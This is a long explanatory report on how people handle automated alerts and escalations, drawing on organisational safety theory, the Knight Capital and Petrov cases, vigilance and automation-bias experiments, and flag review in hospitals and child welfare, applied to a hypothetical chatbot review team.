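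In a 2000 paper on organisational silence, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argue that managers who fear criticism and assume they know best tend to centralise decisions and provide few ways to raise concerns. They argue that employees then compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The paper is theoretical, but in a small interview study they later conducted with Patricia Hewlin, 85% of 40 employees said they had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. Many said they feared being seen as troublemakers, and many thought nothing would change.

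The second reason is that reviewers may stop escalating cases if senior staff turn down nearly all of them. This could make the system's records misleading, because the log will show reviewers closing dangerous cases even though the cause was a series of earlier decisions by senior staff.

People may also escalate a case so that they can stop thinking about it. Passing a case up is usually the safest choice for the person who does it, and laboratory experiments suggest that people often do less when they share responsibility. A case can therefore reach several people who each assume that someone else is dealing with it.

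### How an unwritten escalation rule forms

Together, these separate theories suggest a plausible sequence of events for a team that reviews flags, but no single study establishes the whole sequence.

Suppose a chatbot company tells its reviewers to escalate "credible threats" but doesn't define the term. A reviewer reads a user's detailed fantasy about shooting a former boss and asks a colleague whether it counts. They notice the user hasn't mentioned a date, so they close the case. When a similar case arrives, the reviewer remembers the first one and closes the new one too. After a few months the team closes every threat without a date, and new reviewers learn this as if it were the rule.

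Working from cases can be reasonable, and OpenAI's staff reportedly developed their referral criteria by discussing about ten of them. But the hypothetical team never wrote its rule down, so its company's lawyers have never reviewed it, and a new reviewer who thinks it is wrong has no document to challenge.

Experience will also seem to confirm the rule. If the cases it covers are about as risky as the average flag in the earlier example, each has a 0.9% chance of involving a dangerous user. After the team has closed 50 of them, there is a 64% chance that none involved a dangerous user (0.991^50). Even if one did, the reviewers may never find out.

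Then an unusual case arrives late on a Friday. The user gives no date, but describes the entrances to a particular building and mentions having bought a rifle. Under the unwritten rule, the reviewer should close the case. The reviewer is uneasy and looks for someone to ask, but the team leader thinks the lawyers decide on police referrals, while the lawyers think they only advise. With more time, the reviewer could probably find out who has the authority. The team's last case didn't involve a rifle purchase, but under pressure the easiest course is to handle this one the same way.

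### The case for informal judgement

Some safety researchers think this picture is unfair to the people doing the work. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish researcher, distinguishes work as imagined, which is how managers and procedure writers think people do a job, from work as done. The idea goes back to French-speaking ergonomists of the 1950s, who compared the tasks employers prescribed with what workers actually did, so the evidence for it comes largely from ordinary workplaces.

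According to Hollnagel, workers continually adjust how they work, trading some thoroughness for speed, because no procedure covers every situation and nobody has unlimited time. These adjustments are usually why the work succeeds, but occasionally the same kind of adjustment leads to an accident. Hollnagel's approach, Safety-II, treats safety as the ability to succeed under changing conditions and encourages organisations to study the many days on which things go well.

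On this view, managers whose reviewers ignore a written procedure should first find out what the shortcuts achieve. A reviewer may have learned to recognise a song lyric that keeps triggering the detector, and requiring a full review each time could create a backlog. In the earlier example, the team could review 1,100 flags a week and received 1,009. If stricter rules made each review take 10% longer, the team's capacity would fall to 1,000 a week and the backlog would grow indefinitely.

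Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, argued in a 2003 article that people can fail by following a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, or by departing from one that does. Investigators can blame them either way. He sees procedures as resources that people must learn to apply skillfully, and doubts that compliance alone makes work safe.

The Challenger case supports his argument. NASA sensibly required quantitative evidence for engineering recommendations so that no one would launch on intuition alone. On the night of the teleconference, the same requirement counted against engineers who felt they shouldn't launch but lacked the data to prove it. Vaughan thinks such concerns should have been enough to stop the launch, and that an informal, cooperative discussion might have ended differently.

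The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is trustworthy only where the environment is regular and people have a good chance to learn its patterns. Firefighters and nurses often work in such conditions, but reviewers looking for planned attacks rarely do, because true cases are so uncommon and most closed cases produce no feedback. The argument for informal judgement is therefore strong when reviewers are recognising a familiar false alarm, but much weaker when they are deciding that an unfamiliar user is harmless.

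### The trouble with learning from disasters

Rasmussen, Snook and Vaughan all relied heavily on disasters that had already happened, which makes it hard to know how dangerous drift is. If investigators find that teams had drifted from their procedures in 90% of disasters, but 90% of all teams have drifted, then drift doesn't help them predict which team is likely to have a disaster. The likelihood ratio from the previous section would be 1. Rasmussen warns that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice.

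Together, the theories are also flexible enough to explain both a disaster in which people departed from the rules, as in Iraq, and one in which people followed them, as at NASA. Because they can explain either outcome afterwards, they need to make some predictions beforehand.

Vaughan came close to making a prediction in 1997, when she wrote that the reforms after Challenger had left many of the organisational causes in place. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and a later edition of her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), has a new preface about the similar decision-making that preceded that loss. She gave no date or probability, so her warning is a weak test of her explanation, but she wrote it before the second accident and so without hindsight.

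An organisation that reviews flags could run a better test by taking a random sample of the flags its reviewers closed in ordinary weeks and checking how many should have been escalated under the written rule. It could then follow what happened both in those cases and in the ones that were correctly closed. Serious harm is rare, so even a large sample might contain no attacks, but it would at least show how far practice had moved from the rule.

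### Knight Capital: 97 emails that were not alerts

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. When it installed new software in July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, found that no second technician checked the installation and that no written procedure required anyone to.

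From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails named the order-sending system and described an error, "Power Peg disabled", which referred to old code that was still on the eighth server. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the old code began sending orders and could not detect when to stop. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

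As soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit and had no automatic alerts. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

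Practical drift explains only part of this. Ignoring the emails was an informal practice, perhaps harmless on most mornings, but no written rule existed for it to drift from. The firm's compliance reviews fit the theories better. Knight had written procedures for checking its controls, but staff disagreed about whether these required them to evaluate the controls or merely confirm that they existed. An earlier assessment had mostly produced an inventory. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test to generate live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on the system involved without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

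The case is also a problem for the Safety-II school, because technical staff were completely free to improvise and made things worse. Hollnagel or Dekker might fairly reply that Knight hadn't given its staff the information or preparation they needed to improvise well. Even so, a rule to disconnect the system first and investigate afterwards would have been much easier for them to follow.

The SEC, which brought the case, believed in hindsight that a second check of the installation, or a procedure for monitoring the emails, could have prevented the losses. It also announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

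### Stanislav Petrov: an override that turned out to be right

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more within minutes. The system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he had very clear instructions to report any missile strike to the leadership and to base that decision on the computer readouts. Instead, he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

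He was right. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for a launch.

Petrov had some evidence for his decision. Radar operators told him that they could see no missiles, although the protocol gave them only a supporting role. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks so easily. But the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) points out that ground radar could pick up missiles only well after a launch. The lack of missiles on radar in the first few minutes therefore didn't prove much. Petrov put his confidence at about 50%.

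This supports Dekker's argument that a procedure can be wrong for the situation. The protocol required Petrov to rely on the satellites, and he knew the radar was more dependable. But he believed that any of his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack. The Soviet Union's protection against this false alarm therefore depended partly on who was working that night. The case is famous because Petrov was right. If an officer had dismissed a real attack for the same reasons, people would cite him as proof that officers should follow the protocol.

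It is also unclear how much depended on him. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. Researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, consider the danger more serious. They say confirming the attack could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the chain of command to receive a launch order.

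Petrov passed the alarm on to his superiors with his own assessment, though popular versions often say he kept it from them. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on his interview with the Washington Post, the system had already automatically alerted general staff headquarters. If that is correct, his superiors had both the computer's warning and his reasons for doubting it, and they could have overruled him.

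## Experiments on how people respond to alerts

In the invented chatbot example, reviewers escalate 80% of the dangerous accounts no matter how rare those accounts are. Experiments suggest that real reviewers would be less consistent. How well people respond to a warning depends on how rare the danger is, how many false alarms they have seen, how much they trust the software and how many other people received the same warning.

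### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The volunteers could look for as long as they liked, but they gave up sooner when tools were rare. The reviewers in the invented example would face similar conditions, since only 0.9% of their flags are real.

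Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults search pictures for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half of them could press a key to change their previous answer. Without the key, misses rose from 10% when tools were common to 31% when only 2% of pictures contained one. With the key, misses rose from 4% to 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. People often noticed the tool only after they had pressed the button for "absent".

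Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists make this mistake, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the volunteers spent less than three seconds. Radiologists still seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory.

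The two settings differed in the consequences of a false alarm as well as in the number of cancers. A false alarm in the laboratory wouldn't send a healthy woman for more tests, so the radiologists may have been more willing to report a doubtful shadow there. But their false alarms rose only from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues add that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real.

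Boredom may be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. For a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked immediately afterwards whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. However, they relied on what people said just after searching. People often realise that they have just missed something, as the correction key showed, and may then decide that they can't have been concentrating.

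Some of this reluctance to refer flags is sensible, since a doubtful flag is more likely to be harmless when danger is rare. But where a missed attack is far worse than a false referral, it leads reviewers to dismiss doubtful flags they should refer.

Because of this effect, a company that tests its reviewers on a sample in which half the accounts are dangerous will probably overestimate how many they catch on an ordinary shift. A detector with fewer false alarms may also help more than the earlier arithmetic suggested. That arithmetic used a fixed catch rate of 80%, but reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the dangerous accounts if they came across them more often.

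Reviewers may miss the rarest kind of violation even when their queue is full of real ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 types of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees hundreds of scams and insults a day could similarly overlook the one user planning an attack.

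### Repeated false alarms

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. Their bodies showed weaker signs of fear the second time. He described this loss of credibility in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, and researchers now call it the cry-wolf effect.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either every alarm or none.

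Matching works badly, even though it feels reasonable. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and a student can't tell which. Answering 75% of them at random gives the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while answering all of them gives it 75% of the time. When only 25% are true, matching leaves three-quarters of the real emergencies unanswered.

Unlike these students, a flag reviewer can open the case and check. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much this matters in four experiments with 256 participants. People used an alarm system to help with a simulated quality-control job while doing other tasks. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. When people couldn't check the alarms, and half or fewer were true, most people ignored a significant number of them. When they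 could check each alarm against the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small when the researchers made checking more laborious, but adding another task did affect how people responded.

So the cry-wolf effect may be a greater danger further along the chain. The reviewer can read the conversation, but a manager with a one-paragraph summary or a police officer with a short referral has much less information for checking the flag. If their last twenty cases were false alarms, they may discount the next one. The workload result also suggests that a team that checks its flags properly in a quiet week may stop doing so in a busy one.

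False alarms can also change what people do between alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley studied compliance and reliance in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. In their experiment, 32 students steered a cursor while an automated monitor helped them watch for faults. A monitor that missed faults reduced their reliance, but one that gave false alarms reduced both their compliance and their reliance. The students stopped trusting its alarms and also spent effort checking for faults when it was silent. A review team with a poor detector could likewise give up on its alerts, as the public health reviewers did, and also spend time checking cases it hadn't flagged.

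### Over-reliance on automated advice

People can also trust software too much, especially when it is usually right. This tendency, called automation bias, leads them to follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the software hasn't flagged.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in 1999, using students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that announced events on the gauges, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the aid, although the students had learned that the gauges were always correct.

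Airline pilots did no better in a study that Mosier and her colleagues published a year earlier. In a realistic simulator, they overlooked about 55% of the automation failures that affected the flight. The pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, even though the other instruments showed nothing wrong.

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms can have a similar effect. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and his colleagues gave the same 60 cases to 20 readers who had the software's marks and 19 who did not. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The readers with the software found fewer cancers overall, and the gap was widest for those cancers. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argued that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about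 the causes. If the software usually marks cancers, the lack of a mark is real evidence that a scan is clear, and a reader who gives it some weight isn't being lazy.

For flag reviewers, missed warnings matter more than wrong advice, because review teams don't normally read accounts that the detector leaves unflagged. Even within a flagged account, the software may highlight one angry message but not a more worrying one sent two days earlier. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted message will see a man losing his temper and miss the more worrying message.

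Reviewers can be given an explanation of each flag, or a score that shows how confident the software is. Experiments on these aids have had disappointing results, although Gaube and colleagues suggest that both may be prerequisites for effective oversight. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a detectable difference. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

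Few of those experiments resemble a search for rare and dangerous users, so explanations may still help there, probably depending on what they contain. Participants in experiments by Manzey and colleagues made better use of alarms when they could see the underlying data. That is another reason to show reviewers the passage that triggered a flag, since a fluent paragraph about why the user seems dangerous gives them nothing to check.

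### People supervising AI agents

The newest experiments put people in charge of AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each completed six small programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions and couldn't guarantee correct code.

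Participants readily noticed the faults when the check failed. But when the check passed and gave no warning, most people accepted it. They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where a hidden defect survived, the participant also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure would therefore reveal very little. Asking how carefully they had checked was somewhat more useful, because people who caught one defect and missed the other usually reported checking more carefully for the one they caught.

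Time was a better indicator of whether participants fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair. Those who caught defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A manager who judges reviewers by their visible activity could therefore reward those who miss defects.

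Programming skill also mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For a review team, this suggests hiring people who know about violence or mental health over people who are only used to the software.

The results on learning are mixed. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier code performed. Feedback and practice may both have helped, but the experiment can't separate their effects because every participant received feedback. A visible failure seemed to make people alert only briefly. When a hidden defect came in the next task, they fixed 12 of 24, but after one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from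 only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Supervision can still be worth having. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to trick people, for example into paying for something they don't want. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised an AI agent on another eight. When supervising, they watched a playback of the agent's actions, letting it continue if they approved and skipping ahead if they disagreed. Supervision helped people avoid the tricks, but it took more mental effort and narrowed their attention.

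These sessions were too short to show much about a full shift. The classic evidence on fatigue comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who in the 1940s had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. US airport security officers work at the X-ray screen for at most 30 minutes at a time, possibly because of such findings, though Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) wrote that the origin of the limit was unclear and proposed ways to test it. For AI supervisors, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes measuring whether people disagree with the agent less often over time. A review team could do this with its existing logs by comparing how many flags people escalate in the first and last hours of a shift.

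### Several people, one alert

In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané published an experiment in which New York University students discussed their problems over an intercom, each alone in a room. One speaker, actually a recording, began to have a seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. The more people students thought were listening, the less often they went for help before the seizure ended. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. Many of the students who did nothing were visibly upset rather than indifferent.

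The other listeners were recordings too. If they had been real people who behaved like the student, the chance that at least one of them would go for help is easy to calculate:

| People who could hear the seizure | Chance that each one helps | Chance that at least one helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The person in danger would be about as safe with one listener as with five. If reviewers behave like this, a company that pays five people to review each alert is about as well protected as if it paid one. Knight Capital's 97 emails went to a group, and no one acted on them before the market opened.

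Later studies qualify the experiment's result. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In a 2020 article, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were there.

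Flag review is probably more like the intercom experiment than a street fight, where everyone can see that something is wrong and whether anyone has stepped in. A flag is ambiguous, and a reviewer working from home may not know whether a colleague has opened it. A screen showing who has taken each case would remove part of this uncertainty.

Sharing the work doesn't reliably cure the low-prevalence effect either. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was interrupting the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

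### From students to professional reviewers

The low-prevalence effect and automation bias carry over to professionals better than the other findings. Radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience missed rare cancers about as often as volunteers missed rare tools. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in 125 screeners during their final evaluation. Pilots and mammogram readers, like students, relied too much on software.

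In laboratory searches reported by Duke University (2013), however, 206 US airport security staff were much slower and less sloppy than students and other civilians. Training therefore seems to make people more careful, although they can still miss targets that are rare.

Higher stakes may help too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) links motivation to better performance. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets made people find them faster and more accurately, but target frequency still affected performance more than reward did. In a follow-up to their flight experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. A reviewer who must write down a reason for closing each flag is similarly accountable.

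The difference in tasks is a bigger obstacle. Most of these experiments had a correct answer that a careful person could see, such as a hammer in a picture or a fault on a gauge. A reviewer may read every word of a violent story and still not know whether the user means it. Pressing the wrong key probably explains few errors when each case takes several minutes. But reviewers could easily grow reluctant to call anything dangerous, since most of the stories are harmless.

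Participants also usually worked alone, while a reviewer can ask a colleague or a lawyer. Asking could correct a mistake, or it could spread the team's unwritten rule. Fear of legal trouble might make reviewers escalate more than the experiments predict. The best evidence would come from the reviewers' own queue. The mammogram study shows that researchers can collect it without disrupting the work, since none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case.

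## What happens to flags in hospitals, child welfare and banks

Hospitals, child welfare agencies and banks were reviewing automated flags long before chatbots were widely used. Some gave researchers access to their records, and one large bank had to give prosecutors access. The staff knew their cases were real and did the work for months or years, which a laboratory experiment can't easily reproduce. But nobody controlled the conditions, so the records are better evidence of what people did than of why.

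### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and warns about allergies, interactions with other drugs, duplicate orders and unsuitable doses. The doctor is supposed to read the warning and change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list. In practice, doctors override most alerts. A 2006 research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%.

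A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert. For example, a patient's record may list an allergy to a drug that she has since taken safely many times. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients by Karen Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and the researchers judged about 60% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert. About 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, compared with about 2% of the overrides of alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's poor kidney function. A hospital that tried only to lower its override rate could press doctors to obey alerts they were right to ignore.

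Adrian Wong and colleagues did a similar study in intensive care, also published in 2018, and judged 82% of about 2,400 overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 cases of actual or potential harm from the drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. On these figures, fewer than one override in five was inappropriate, yet more than half of the cases followed an inappropriate one, which the override rate alone would not show.

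Busy doctors may type anything that lets them override an alert and continue, so the recorded reasons may not help a hospital tell good overrides from bad ones. Amy Grizzle and colleagues examined overrides of drug-interaction alerts at six US veterans' medical centres in 2007. They rated only about 20% of the reasons given for overriding the most serious alerts as useful to someone checking the order.

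In 2013, a hospital in San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the same institution, reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The prescribing doctor had typed the right number, but the computer was set to multiply it by the boy's weight. An overdose alert appeared, but she and a pharmacist both dismissed it. They were used to dismissing alerts all day, and this one looked much like the trivial ones. The boy had a seizure but survived.

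### Patients who meet the criteria for an emergency call

A medication alert interrupts the doctor, who has to act to dismiss it. But staff on an ordinary ward can miss a flag that a patient is starting to deteriorate by carrying on with their work.

Many hospitals have an emergency team of critical-care staff who will come to any ward. Nurses measure vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and in many hospitals they combine these into an early warning score. The written protocol lists the scores or measurements at which staff must call the team, and it often lets them call if they are worried about a patient. Detecting the problem and calling the team make up the system's "afferent limb", named after the nerves that carry signals towards the brain. Afferent limb failure means that a patient met the written criteria and nobody called the team before a serious event such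 as a cardiac arrest. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* (2016) also counts late calls as failures, and traces failures to three stages: detecting the abnormal signs, recording them and acting on them.

Hospital staff often call the rapid response team late, or not at all, when a patient meets the documented criteria for a call. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 studies, nine of which measured missed or late calls. The rates ranged from 21% to 57% of patients with documented criteria, and the delays from 15 minutes to 24 hours. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found a rate of 22% in 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* (2017) reports that staff at a Danish hospital had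 followed the whole protocol in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events (8%). This test is stricter because the protocol also covers how often nurses take measurements, and they were late with these in 81% of the cases.

Comparing wards on this measure can be misleading. One study in Difonzo's review found afferent limb failure in 81% of patients on wards with automated monitoring and 53% on ordinary wards. But the automated wards recorded breathing rates far more often (75% of the time, compared with 17%), and a failure to act on an abnormal rate can be counted only if the rate was recorded. At least some of the gap is probably due to more complete records rather than less responsive nurses.

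In one survey that Difonzo describes, when bedside staff did not make the call, 52% of the time it was because they believed they had the situation under control.

Rank also affects who calls the team. Written rules usually let a nurse call directly, but by custom nurses ask the patient's own doctor first. In a Canadian survey, 76% of nurses said they would ask the doctor first. At an Indian cancer hospital described in *Evaluation of Automated Alert and Activation of Medical Emergency Team*, both nurses and doctors were allowed to call, but doctors made practically all the calls, after a nurse had told a junior doctor and the doctor had examined the patient. This extra step might filter out unnecessary calls, but doctors aren't necessarily quicker to call once they know. In another study in Difonzo's review, 29% of doctors' calls were late, compared with 18% of nurses' calls.

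*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview and observation studies with 599 participants in seven countries. Nurses were afraid of looking stupid or being told off, and some had been told off. In eight of the studies, staff said that the team they called had responded badly or hadn't come at all, which made them less willing to call again. Responders complained that some nurses called them to get rid of a patient. Junior staff described telling a senior colleague about a deteriorating patient, watching the colleague do nothing and then getting the blame. Some assistant nurses in Singapore wanted the patient's chart to show that they had reported the problem.

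Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025) interviewed six nurses at an Ontario hospital for *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*. Their main theme was that nurses make the decision to call more complicated than it needs to be. Interviews with six volunteers from one hospital can't establish how common this is, but the finding fits the larger body of interviews.

Some of the missed calls are sensible. A patient with chronic lung disease may have abnormal readings every day, so the score keeps triggering calls he doesn't need. Doctors can officially adjust the limits for such patients, but staff in O'Neill and colleagues' studies said this rarely happened, so nurses either ignored the score or made pointless calls.

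Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,068 emergency calls at a hospital in Bern in *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*. Each hour between the first abnormal score and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days. If that figure holds for long delays, a ten-hour delay would mean about 34% higher odds (1.03^10). The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but late calls may also be more common for patients who are harder to diagnose or whose doctors already expect them to die.

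Most of these studies also start from patients who had a serious event or for whom someone eventually called the team. They leave out patients who met the criteria, got no call and recovered, so the published rates can't show how often nurses were right not to call. The rates also don't show whether the teams save lives, and trials on that question have had mixed results.

Practice can move closer to the written rule over time, though theories of drift might predict the opposite. In one of Difonzo's studies, the share of late calls was 40% in an earlier group of patients and 22% five years after the hospital had introduced its emergency team. Staff may have needed time to get used to a rule that conflicted with the established order of who calls whom.

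### The Epic sepsis model

Nurses and doctors can also blame the detector, sometimes fairly. Sepsis occurs when the body damages its own organs in responding to an infection, and early treatment with antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Many hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

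In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A flag roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, which puts the model at the bottom of the range Pollanen found for court risk scores using the same measure.

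The researchers also examined how often the model's alerts would have given doctors new information. Only 183 of the sepsis patients, or 7%, had been flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. A doctor who learned to ignore these alerts would occasionally have missed something, but that might have been a reasonable tradeoff. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as hospitals are supposed to do before using it.

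These results describe the model's first version. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients. The antibiotics change matters because a doctor who orders them often suspects sepsis already. Fahad Kamran and colleagues measured this problem in 2024, using older records from Michigan. When they counted only the scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model did no better than chance.

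A weak detector can still be useful if the right people respond to it. In a randomised trial that Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022, an emergency department in Ohio showed the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for about half of some 600 flagged patients. Those patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours on average, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The Michigan and Ohio findings are compatible, because a reminder can speed up treatment even when the doctor already suspects the diagnosis. Hospitals can now train the model themselves, so results from either state are only a rough guide to its performance elsewhere.

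### Child welfare: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. They decide which reports to screen in, which means a social worker will investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20 using county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health.

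The model's placement score estimates the risk that the county will later remove a child from the home. If the score is 18 or more, the screen displays the label "mandatory screen-in". The county's procedure still allows a screener to close the report, but only with a supervisor's approval.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers the period up to the end of 2017. It excludes reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those of sexual abuse, leaving 11,802 in which the screener had a choice. Staff screened in only 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, and supervisors had allowed the rest to go uninvestigated.

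A technical fault created a natural experiment that helped the researchers judge whether those overrides were wise, which is ordinarily hard to tell. For part of the time, the software had wrongly read some of the families' records as zeros, so it showed screeners scores that were too high or too low. Most of the errors were small. The researchers could later recalculate the scores and compare the screeners' decisions with both versions.

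The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the scores on their screens. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They were also just as likely to investigate a family that should have had the mandatory label even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

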